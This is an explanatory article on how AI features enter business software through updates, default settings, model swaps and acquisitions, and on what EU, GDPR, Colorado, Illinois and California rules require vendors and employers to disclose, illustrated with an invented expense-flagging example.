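# Oversight of AI features embedded in ordinary business software

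## What embedded AI features are and how they enter business software

An embedded AI feature is a function inside a larger program whose output comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The output may be a score, a ranking, an amount read from a photographed receipt, or a draft email. Companies now have such features in the programs they use to pay expenses, hire staff, choose suppliers and write documents. The vendor is the company that makes and sells the program, the deployer is the organization that uses it in its own work, and the user is the employee who operates it. Much of the output concerns someone else, the affected person, such as a claimant or a job applicant, who may never see the program.

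Oversight means that these people can find out that a model is at work, and that someone checks what it does. The decision to adopt a separate AI product gives oversight an obvious starting point, which is often missing when a model is added to a program already in use.

### Models, fixed rules and chatbots

Business software made automatic decisions long before it contained models. An expense program can have a rule that sends any hotel bill above $250 a night to a manager. A person wrote that rule, anyone can read it, and it gives the same answer every time. A model's developer instead trains it on past examples, such as old claims that auditors marked as proper or improper, and the model scores new claims using patterns in those examples. People did not write those patterns and often cannot describe them.

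The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, makes roughly the same distinction. It defines an AI system partly by the capacity to infer, from the input, how to generate an output. The European Commission calls that capacity indispensable in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) and excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet. Fraud detection trained on labelled transactions is one of its examples of AI. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even where they technically use machine learning. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that this adds to the confusion. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a deployer cannot tell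 from a score on a screen whether the software that produced it counts as AI.

Some products combine embedded AI features with ordinary automation. *AI‑Assisted Configuration for Audit Rules* describes a tool in SAP Concur, a widely used expense program, that uses AI to write an audit rule from an administrator's plain-language description. The tool is an embedded AI feature. If the finished rule then runs like any other, the rule itself is ordinary automation, because the model writes it but never judges an expense claim.

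An embedded AI feature puts its output among the program's ordinary data, so a figure in a "risk" column looks just like the invoice total beside it. An employee who opens a chatbot, by contrast, knows that it runs on a model, chooses the question and transfers the answer into the work by hand. Embedded features also differ in how much they do without being asked. Among the functions that Google (2025) listed for its office programs, "Help me write" does nothing until someone types a request, while AI classification in Drive, the file store, can label sensitive files continuously once the IT team has set it up.

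### Hidden from whom

A feature is hidden from the user when the employee sees the output but does not know that a model produced it. It is hidden from the deployer when the people responsible for the software, in IT, legal or management, do not know that it exists or is turned on. It is hidden from the affected person when a model has scored their claim, application or bid without their knowledge.

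Some of the people involved with an AI feature may know about it while others do not. A recruiter may know that a model sorted the list of applicants, and the HR department may have signed a contract for that feature, while the applicants know nothing about it. In another firm, an employee may use automatic meeting summaries every day while the IT department has no record of them. A label on the screen would inform a recruiter who didn't know about the sorting, but the applicants would never see it.

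### An invented expense system

In an invented example, a company's employees file 10,000 expense claims a month, of which 200 break company policy. A model inside the expense program scores every claim and flags 300 for a human approver, and 150 of those break policy. The program automatically pays the other 9,700, including 50 that break policy.

| | Breaks policy | Within policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
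| Flagged for an approver | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Paid automatically | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model catches three quarters of the violations, and half of its flags are wrong. The vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, since the model sorts 9,800 of 10,000 claims correctly. A program that flagged nothing would also be 98% accurate, because only 200 of the claims are violations.

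The claimant sees a status line, either "paid" or "under review". Each month the people who filed 150 proper claims wait for their money without learning why, and they may well assume that an approver picked them out.

The approver sees 300 claims, each with a mark such as "Policy check: review". An approver who thinks a fixed rule produced the mark will assume the claim broke that rule and be inclined to refuse it. That assumption is wrong for half the claims. Approvers can find these errors by opening the receipts in their queue, but they cannot find the 50 bad claims that the program paid, because those never reach them.

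The finance head's monthly summary shows 300 claims reviewed, 150 violations stopped, and 97% of claims paid without any staff time. These results may be good, but the summary leaves out the total of 200 violations and the 50 that were paid. We know those figures only because the example is made up. A real finance head would have to pull paid claims and have someone check them. With one bad claim in every 194 paid, a random sample of 100 would contain none about 60% of the time.

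The vendor knows the model, its version and the threshold that determines how many claims it flags. The vendor may also receive the approvers' verdicts on the flagged claims, but it gets none on the paid ones, so its measurements have the same gap as the finance head's summary. If the vendor changes the model or the threshold, the model may flag 200 or 500 claims next month, and nobody in the company will know why.

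Two hypothetical examples show the same arrangement in hiring and purchasing. In the first, an HR program ranks 400 CVs and the recruiter reads only the top thirty, so the other 370 are passed over although nobody rejected them. The European Commission notes that a recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, becomes a decision once the software applies it automatically. A recruiter who never reads further down the list comes close to this even though the software doesn't apply the ranking automatically. In the second example, a purchasing program shows a risk score beside each supplier's name. A buyer passes over a small firm with a poor score, and the firm never learns that it was scored or that the data behind the score were out of date.

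### How features arrive without a purchase

The simplest way for an AI feature to enter business software is through an update. Vendors run much business software on their own servers and can change it for every customer at once. SAP Concur, for example, is adding a check that looks for missing data, duplicates and mismatches in receipts while an employee is still filling in the claim. SAP Concur's *AI-assisted pre-submit receipt check* describes it as a feature for all users of Concur Expense. According to juliadama, who works on the company's release team, selected customers had it in early 2026, general release was planned for the third quarter, and its suggestions do not block a claim. The claimant uses the check and sees its output directly, so this case is milder than the invented one. SAP Concur also sells Verify, which uses AI to review every expense report. SAP lists Verify as a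 separate add-on in *Automate expense audits with AI*, so customers have to order it, unlike the receipt check.

Google made a much larger change in January 2025. Until then, companies had to buy an add-on to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in Workspace programs (Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Meet and others). On January 15 Google stopped selling the add-on and included the features in its ordinary Business and Enterprise plans. Business customers began to receive them that day and Enterprise customers on January 29. Dischler (2025), in *Google Workspace enables the future of AI-powered work for every business*, gave the new price of one common plan as $14 per user a month, which was $2 more than the plan had cost without Gemini and $18 less than it had cost with the add-on. New customers paid the new price from January 16, but existing customers paid it only from March 17 or their next renewal, whichever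 came later. A firm halfway through an annual contract could therefore have had the features for months before its bill changed. Google's notice directed administrators to controls for the features but did not state which features would be on by default.

The second route is the default setting, which makes a feature active for every customer unless an administrator turns it off. Microsoft took this route with outside models in Copilot, the AI assistant in its Microsoft 365 office programs. In September 2025 customers could opt in to models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, under Anthropic's own terms, according to a Microsoft notice reposted in itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*. Microsoft then made Anthropic a sub-processor, another company to which a vendor passes customers' data. It added a new switch to the administrators' console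 on December 8, 2025, and the arrangement took effect on January 7, 2026. The switch was on by default for most commercial customers and off by default in the EU, the neighboring EFTA countries and the UK. Government clouds had no switch.

A later notice, which itelio reposted in *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, partly reversed the European default. From May 4, 2026, Anthropic's models would be available by default to European and British customers in Copilot for Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. A separate, narrower setting controlled this change, so an administrator who found the main switch off in January could still have Claude working on the company's spreadsheets in May. Microsoft says this processing takes place outside its EU Data Boundary, its commitment to keep European customers' data in the region.

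The interval was shorter for OpenAI models, at fifteen days. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), dated July 9, announced a setting that was off that day but would turn on for eligible customers on July 24 unless an administrator chose "No users".

In both cases, most of these customers knew that they had an AI assistant, but a different company's model began handling the text. This third route, a change of the underlying model, can alter the output as well as the path of the data. Users can sometimes see this change more easily than their employers can. For example, Microsoft promised on-screen indicators when Copilot uses Claude. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, found it unclear how the menu of models would distinguish the models that OpenAI runs from the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs itself.

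GitHub, whose Copilot helps programmers write code, has made the third route a standing policy. Models that an administrator never configured are now labeled "inherits default". According to *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), these models become available whenever the general policy is on, which it is by default. Administrators' explicit choices don't change. *Global model policy generally available* (2026) extends this to new models as they appear, except those that require data retention, which stay off by default. An administrator who does nothing therefore accepts other new models before they are released.

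The fourth route is acquisition, in which a vendor buys another company and builds its models into a program that customers already run. Workday, a large HR program, gained HiredScore's tools for ranking job candidates this way in 2024. Customers still list only the original vendor as the program's supplier.

### Why purchasing reviews miss them

When someone asks to buy new software, most organizations have their security, privacy and legal departments review it before anyone signs. *When the AI Arrives Inside Software You Already Bought* (Kovrr, 2026) notes that an embedded feature comes with no invoice, new login or purchase request, and therefore gets no review. The contract doesn't help either if the parties signed it before the feature existed. Kovrr sells software for finding AI features, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its claim that nobody inside the organization knows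 of the change is too strong, since Microsoft and GitHub both gave administrators notice. But the notice goes to whoever runs the software, often with a few weeks to act, and the people who would have reviewed a purchase may never see it.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports on interviews with employees of seven cities. Most AI reached these cities outside a formal tender, through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations or another government's contract. Vendors also added AI to products under existing contracts. Six interviewees described trouble disabling AI features in software that their city could not do without. One city stopped paying for the video-meeting program Zoom because it was uneasy about Zoom's AI notetaker. An employee in a city with a central purchasing system was confident of catching any AI, because everything passed through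 that system. But the system can catch AI only when the city makes a purchase, so it would miss features that vendors add later. The sample leans toward large cities, and smaller ones probably have fewer people to notice such additions.

Even rules written for AI can miss features embedded in ordinary software. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets purchasing requirements for US federal agencies. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, provided the product is widely sold and has substantial uses apart from AI. For software that isn't excluded, the requirements apply when an agency solicits a new contract or renews an old one, so they don't cover a feature added in the second year of a five-year contract until renewal. OMB suggests that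 agencies consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding AI features.

### The case for AI that stays out of the way

Vendors say that embedding AI in software helps their customers. Dischler argued that many businesses do not know how to begin with AI or cannot afford it, and promised AI "woven into the fabric of every workday". Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) made a more careful argument from hospital research in *Unremarkable AI*. They noted that nearly all computer tools meant to support doctors' decisions had failed in practice over thirty years. To use these tools, doctors had to notice that they needed help, walk to a computer and consult a separate system. Doctors who thought most cases were routine did not do that.

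Yang and colleagues designed software that prepares the slides for meetings at which a team decides whether to implant a mechanical heart pump. A small chart in the top right corner shows the model's prediction of the patient's survival. Doctors can pass over the prediction when it agrees with them, but when it disagrees, everybody in the room can see that, and a nurse can point to the chart without having to contradict a surgeon. The researchers interviewed seventeen heart-pump clinicians at three hospitals and had the slides presented at two of the hospitals' meetings. None of the clinicians objected to having a prediction there. One valued the model because it drew on thousands of cases, whereas "I'm looking at 100 and overweighting the last three I saw."

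The doctors did ask, though, where the model came from and whether clinical trials had validated it. When they heard that none had, some said it was unethical to discuss it. The patients on the slides were fictitious, so the study could not test whether the chart would slow a real decision at the right moment. The chart was unobtrusive but visible to everyone, and the doctors had their own judgment to compare it with. In the invented expense company, no human forms any view of the 9,700 claims that the program pays.

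AI features can need oversight even if most of them are not harmful. Kovrr grants that a summary function in a program that already holds the documents may add very little risk. Critics object that users are not given a choice. Vignoli (2026), in *Yes, no AI is now a feature*, explains that LibreOffice, a free rival to Microsoft's office programs, ships without AI by default because users should choose where a model runs, and a setting that "silently redirects to a single provider is not a choice". Companies also need to do more than find the features. TechTarget's *The next enterprise AI problem is visibility* points out that a list of programs that contain AI does not show what the AI does there or how much employees rely on it. The same article warns that blunt bans push employees toward tools the company cannot see.

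Oversight that stops short of a ban relies on four tools. Disclosure means telling users, deployers or affected people that a model is in use and what it does, so the 150 employees with proper claims would at least know why they are waiting. Calibrated reliance means trusting an output in proportion to how often it is right. For the expense approver, this means treating a flag as equally likely to be right or wrong and opening the receipt. An AI inventory is an organization's record of the AI features it uses, listing each one's owner, purpose, data and risk level. An audit tests how a feature performs on real cases, including those nobody would otherwise check, such as claims the program has already paid.

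## What the law requires to be disclosed to users and affected people

The main disclosure laws in the European Union and the United States require disclosure in particular situations, not for every AI feature. Under the EU AI Act, vendors must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and from December 2027 employers must tell workers and job applicants when a high-risk AI system is used on them. Colorado, Illinois and California require disclosure for certain decisions about a person, such as hiring. The approver in the invented expense company, who sees only the mark "Policy check: review", can fall outside all of these rules, and the employee who filed the claim often can too.

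Legal texts are good evidence of what vendors and employers must do, but not of whether they comply. Most of these duties are too new for anyone to have checked compliance. The EU's interaction rule is four months old, and the Colorado law and California's main rules on automated decisions do not apply until January 1, 2027.

### When people interact with the AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required vendors, which the Act calls providers, to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The employer that uses the software has no duty under Article 50(1). Vendors that violate it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker in *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* (2026).

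On July 20, the European Commission approved its interpretation of the rule, the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts. The European Commission (2026) explained in the covering communication that formal adoption had to wait for translations. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on November 5, now describes the guidelines as adopted, offers them in 23 languages and mentions no change from July.

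The disclosure duty applies if the software is an AI system, the vendor intends it to interact with people, and the interaction is direct. Each condition excludes some embedded features.

The requirement of an AI system removes fixed rules. An out-of-office reply needs no notice, and neither does a fixed limit on hotel bills.

Interaction means a conversational or responsive two-way exchange of information or actions. One request and one reply are enough, and the software may start the exchange. Software that only collects data does not interact, and the European Commission also excludes spam filters from the rule. Google's "Help me write" therefore interacts with its user, but a classifier that labels files in the background does not.

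A person interacts directly with an AI system when they get the output from the system itself, usually in real time or close to it. A customer who receives a reply that a service agent wrote with AI assistance is not interacting directly with the AI. But the vendor's duty to disclose applies even if a human could step in. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the vendor must ensure that the AI replies carry a disclosure, unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them.

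The requirement of a human being includes employees at work and excludes software that only exchanges data with other software.

The Commission then lists systems that fall outside the rule, including recommender systems, automated translation and transcription, text and code auto-completion, and "backend decision-support systems where the user only sees the AI output" and cannot interact with the system. The list covers most of the features that are hardest to notice. Expense flags, ranked lists of applicants and supplier risk scores all belong to the last group.

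The exclusion fits badly with the Commission's stated purpose for the rule, which is to let people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. An approver who mistakes a model's flag for a fixed rule lacks the information to do this, while someone chatting with a bot can at least notice odd answers and ask about them.

The Commission's reading has a sound basis in the wording, since the law refers to systems that "interact directly" with people, and a figure in a column does not interact with anybody. A wider reading would also put notices on spam filters and spelling suggestions, and the Commission worries elsewhere in the guidelines about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere. But the Commission could have excluded auto-completion and still covered decision support, because a writer can tell at a glance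 whether a suggested word is right, while an approver has to open the receipts to check a flag.

In practice, whether the vendor has to disclose a feature depends on the design of the screen. If the expense vendor adds a box in which the approver can ask why the model flagged a claim, the feature starts to interact and the vendor has to disclose it, even though the model and the flag haven't changed. SAP Concur's check of receipts before submission is harder to classify. A regulator might treat its suggestions and the employee's corrections as a responsive exchange, or might treat the check like auto-completion.

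### When the AI is obvious

A vendor need not tell people they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to an average member of the audience who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The European Commission wants to limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". In its view, people's general awareness of chatbots is not enough to make a particular chatbot obvious.

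Its examples of obvious AI include coding assistants sold only to professional developers, and an internal assistant for "properly trained staff" in departments such as HR, legal or procurement who know they are using AI. Chatbots inside helpdesks and online platforms are not obvious, because people may mistake their replies for a human's.

The example of the internal assistant matters a great deal for business software, but it depends on staff training. The customer provides that training, while the vendor has to demonstrate that the AI is obvious. A vendor that adds an assistant to a procurement program by updating it for thousands of firms cannot know how many buyers have had any training. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has meanwhile softened the training duty by replacing the duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy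 with a duty to take measures that support it. A careful vendor will probably show a label anyway, since a label is easy to add and the exception is uncertain.

The person must see the label by the start of the first interaction, and it must be clear and distinguishable. The Commission rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions, vague words such as "assistant", general statements such as "Services on this website use AI", and technical ones such as "this system uses LLMs". One prominent notice is usually enough, but repeated reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings. The Commission's examples of these include insurance, financial advice and complaints handling. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

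Article 50(2) requires vendors to mark AI-written text and AI-made images in a form that machines can detect. The Omnibus gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply. The mark is for detection software, so a colleague who receives an AI-drafted email does not see it. Vendors need not mark text if the tool only assisted with standard editing. Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label published AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This requirement does not cover ordinary office drafts.

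### What AI agents must disclose

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps on someone's behalf, such as booking travel or negotiating a purchase. The European Commission asks more of agents than of any other embedded feature. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The duty to disclose whom it is acting for goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which covers only telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

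Vendors often cannot know in advance whom an agent will contact. In that case, they must design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human, including one who represents a company. The agent should also identify itself to the person who gave it the task, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorization, reporting and validation. The Commission counts relying on another AI system's output as one of these steps, but it does not clearly require the agent to identify the other system.

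If a buyer's AI agent emails a supplier's sales clerk to ask for a lower price, the clerk must be told that an AI wrote the email and whose AI it is. But Article 50 does not entitle the supplier to any disclosure when a risk score leads the buyer to drop that supplier.

### When the AI system is high-risk

Decision support comes under a different part of the AI Act, which depends on how much harm a use could do. Annex III lists high-risk uses. Its employment category covers software for recruiting and selecting people, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also covers software for decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks based on a person's behavior or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behavior.

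The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to sort products into these categories. The guidelines were due by February 2, 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission published the draft on May 19, and its page for the guidelines still offers only that version. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance firm Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation closed on July 23 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, so the draft's examples may change.

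The vendor's intended purpose for a system determines its risk class. Adding a human approver does not lower the class, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the draft, a tool that scores or ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters are free to ignore it, as long as it appreciably affects whom they consider.

The HR examples show where the European Commission would draw the line:

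- A tool that sorts applicants into a "top 5", or into "high fit" and "low fit", is high-risk even though recruiters can override it.
- So is a background check that combines work history, financial data and online activity into a low, medium or high risk. A human formally reviews each file, but the rating largely decides which candidates advance.
- A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen escapes the high-risk class. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, or goes on to compare CVs with the description, it does not.
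- Converting CVs to another file format, or sorting degrees into standard categories without weighing them, counts as preparation. Software that shows an unaltered employment history may fall outside the category altogether.

The third example is useful for anyone reviewing embedded features, because the high-risk version and the exempt version could sit behind the same button.

### The Article 6(3) filter

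The job-description tool is exempt under a provision that lawyers call the filter. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, it must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect deviations from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes.

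The European Commission interprets all four exemptions narrowly. Detecting duplicate files or flagging an incomplete form for return to the applicant is a narrow procedural task, but labeling documents "useful" or "less useful", scoring them or ranking them is not. A preparatory tool may supply general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but it loses the exemption if it makes a specific recommendation on the case.

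Software that profiles people can never use the filter. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behavior or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it may involve no prediction or judgment. The draft gives the example of a system that looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions. Such a system would normally fit the filter, but this one also evaluates the recruiters who made the decisions, so it is profiling them and the vendor cannot exempt it. Scoring how well an applicant suits a job seems to be profiling almost by definition, so vendors of CV rankings are unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

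Vendors apply the filter themselves, and they must document their reasoning, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in the Omnibus, but that Parliament and the Council kept it and allowed a simplified procedure. Without registration, an authority would have no obvious way to learn that the vendor of a hidden feature had exempted itself.

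A vendor also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a feature into modules that look harmless. The Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision. A CV reader that extracts job titles might qualify for the filter on its own, but not as the first stage of a ranking.

### Who gets a notice, and when

Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace (Article 26(7)). Deployers of high-risk systems must also inform anyone about whom the system makes or helps make decisions (Article 26(11)). This second duty covers job applicants, whom the workplace rule may miss.

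In both notices, the employer must tell people that they are subject to the system, but neither paragraph requires it to explain what the system measures, how much it counts in the decision or how often it errs. After a decision, Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Deployer obligations* by RTR, the Austrian telecommunications regulator. They can claim it if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right depends on the earlier notice, because a rejected applicant who doesn't know about the system would not know to ask.

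For high-risk systems, the law requires more than a label. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Vendors must build the system so that these people can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. A recruiter using a high-risk ranking should therefore know far more about it than the expense approver knows about the flag.

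These requirements do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved the start date of the high-risk rules for Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Union says it did so because the technical standards and the national bodies that would assess compliance were late. The Commission's delay in issuing guidelines also contributed, and IAPP reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030.

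Article 111(2) gives a larger concession to systems already in use. If the vendor lawfully put a system on the market before the deadline, the new rules do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. According to Cooley, the exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. It protects "operators", a term that includes deployers under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. An employer whose HR program ranks CVs in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without telling applicants.

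How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. A vendor of hosted software can replace the model that produces a ranking within a few weeks. That looks like a significant change in design, but the vendor would have good reason to call it maintenance. Employers also have an incentive to prefer the older version.

Article 2(11) allows member states to protect workers better than the Act does. National laws on informing and consulting employees also continue to apply.

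### Data protection law in the meantime

European employers must already disclose some information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Articles 13 and 14 require an organization to tell people what personal data it processes and why, whether it got the data from them or from somewhere else. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. A company that checks expense claims must therefore tell its employees that it uses their claims to look for breaches of policy, but it generally doesn't have to tell them that it uses an AI model to do so.

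The GDPR requires further disclosure when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Articles 13 to 15, the organization must disclose that automated decision-making exists and give meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. Article 22 permits these decisions only if a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

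Much therefore depends on how "solely" is interpreted. Data protection authorities do not count routine sign-off as human involvement, and the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, the 370 applicants whose applications no recruiter reads have a good argument that the ranking rejected them. An employee whose flagged claim goes to an approver who opens the receipts has a weaker argument. The European Commission treats data protection duties as separate from Article 50(1), so a chatbot label does not replace a privacy notice.

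### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) ties disclosure to decisions, and applies to those made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The law excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets without machine learning. Otherwise, the technology does not need a trained model, and even a points system that a person wrote can count, so a Colorado employer rarely has to settle whether its software is AI.

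The technology must also "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning one about employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or narrowing the choices. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. Neither does software that summarizes or organizes information for a human reviewer, unless it also produces a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the result.

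Before using the technology, the deployer must give the person clear and conspicuous notice of its use and explain how to learn more. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough, such as a link beside the job application. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has thirty days to describe it in plain language and explain the technology's part in it. The explanation must also set out the person's rights to correct factual errors and to ask for "meaningful human review". The person can then ask for the product's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of data behind the output.

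The definition of that review is the most demanding part of the bill. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and access to the main factors behind the output and the relevant primary evidence, and must be someone who "does not default to the system output". However, a deployer owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and people can demand correction of the facts behind a score or prediction, but not of the score or prediction itself.

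In the CV example, the bill seems to entitle any of the 370 passed-over applicants who live in Colorado to an explanation within thirty days "after making the decision", but it is hard to say when the recruiter made a decision about someone whose CV stayed unread.

### What developers owe their customers

Colorado also requires developers, including companies that sell or license the software, to give each deployer the information it needs to make its own disclosures. Developers must describe the intended uses, the known limitations and risks, and the categories of training data so far as they know them, and must provide instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also supply whatever else the deployer reasonably needs for its own explanations, and must say so when they withhold something.

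They must also report "material updates" within a reasonable time. The bill defines these to include new versions, model parameters and default settings that are likely to change the output in a way that matters to its use. AI features enter business software through the same kinds of changes, without customers noticing. Public release notes suffice if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them. The notice can come after the change, so a customer may learn of a new threshold only after the program has applied it for a while.

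The duties apply only to technology that a developer sold, marketed, configured or licensed to influence consequential decisions. A component maker has no duty if somebody builds its component into such a product without the maker's actual knowledge. The maker of a general language model inside an HR program might rely on this exception, which would leave the HR vendor to document a model it did not train.

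### Exclusions, enforcement and the act it replaced

The bill's exclusions include "technologies used for fraud prevention", with identity verification, monitoring and legally required reporting as examples. This exclusion is not limited to banks or to fraud against the public, and a vendor could describe almost any expense-checking model as fraud prevention. An employee whose reimbursement is late would find it hard to argue otherwise. Reimbursement also may not fit the bill's covered decisions, which concern access to a job and compensation for it. A detailed explanation of fraud checks could teach people to evade them, but telling staff that a model scores their claims would reveal much less.

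Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. If a company can correct a violation, the attorney general must normally give it sixty days to do so before taking action. The Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the law will depend heavily on companies choosing to comply and on complaints from people who saw a notice.

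The history of Colorado's 2024 AI act explains why the new bill replaced it, though the bill itself gives no reason. The act, Senate Bill 24-205, required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, risk-management programs and regular impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly asked legislators to improve it. Technology companies objected to the cost, especially for small firms, and the legislature postponed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. President Trump then named the act in a December 2025 executive order as an example of excessive state regulation. The new bill drops the duty of care, the programs and the assessments.

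Critics of the replacement are right that nobody now has to look for bias before using a ranking, and that a rejected applicant cannot find it alone. Even if each of the 370 received a perfect explanation, none of them would see that the ranking favored one group. Defenders can answer that an impact assessment mostly stays in a company's files, whereas a notice reaches the person concerned. Discrimination also remains illegal, and the new bill divides fault between developer and deployer and voids contract terms that shift a company's own liability for discrimination to the other side. The 2024 act left enforcement to the attorney general, so the public has not lost a right to sue under it. The new bill drops the old act's general duty to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, but otherwise gives up little on disclosure. The greater loss is the requirement to test for bias.

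### Illinois and California

Illinois has the simplest rule. House Bill 3773, which amended the Illinois Human Rights Act and took effect on January 1, 2026, requires employers to notify workers and applicants when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge or decisions on the terms and conditions of employment. The duty applies regardless of how much the AI influenced the result. Illinois defines AI much as the EU does, so software that only follows fixed rules is not covered. The statute leaves the timing and form of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights. The statute also forbids AI use that has a discriminatory effect. Workers can file a charge with the department and may later sue, whereas individuals cannot sue over Colorado's notices.

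California has two sets of rules. One set, the Civil Rights Council's regulations, took effect on October 1, 2025. These regulations apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years, but they do not create a general duty to notify applicants.

The notice duty comes from California Privacy Protection Agency regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026, though businesses have until January 1, 2027 to meet the requirements on automated decision-making. Those requirements apply to the larger businesses that the state's consumer privacy act covers, and to significant decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal. A business must explain its use of the technology beforehand, answer requests for information about it and, with exceptions, let people opt out. An employer can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal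 to a human who can overturn the decision. In hiring, it can also refuse if it uses the tool only to judge applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

California's threshold for requiring notice is higher than Colorado's. The technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means the business uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the notice by having someone do this review, which may be better for the applicant than the notice.

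New York City's Local Law 144 also requires notice to candidates, alongside a yearly bias audit.

### Three features under each law

The table applies these rules to the invented expense flag, CV ranking and supplier-risk score. The entries are interpretations, and courts have tested few of them.

| Law | Expense flag | CV ranking | Supplier-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1), since August 2, 2026 | No notice; the approver only sees the output | No notice; the recruiter only sees the output | No notice; the buyer only sees the output |
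| AI Act, high-risk rules, from December 2, 2027 | Notice to workers if the model evaluates their behavior; otherwise probably none | Notice to applicants, and an explanation on request | None for a company; notice possible for a freelancer |
| GDPR | Purposes of data use; logic only if the program decides alone | Purposes of data use; probably also the logic, for CVs that nobody reads | None for a company; purposes of data use for a sole trader |
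| Colorado, from January 1, 2027 | Probably none | Notice before use, explanation within 30 days, human review | None |
| Illinois, since January 1, 2026 | Notice if flags feed into discipline or the terms of employment | Notice | None |
| California privacy rules, from January 1, 2027 | None if the approver really reviews the claim | Notice if nobody reviews the low-ranked CVs | None for a company; notice possible for an independent contractor |

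Every law in the table except Article 50(1) can entitle applicants to some information about the CV ranking. Applicants will not all get it at the same time, and those in Europe may wait longest if their employer's system predates the 2027 deadline.

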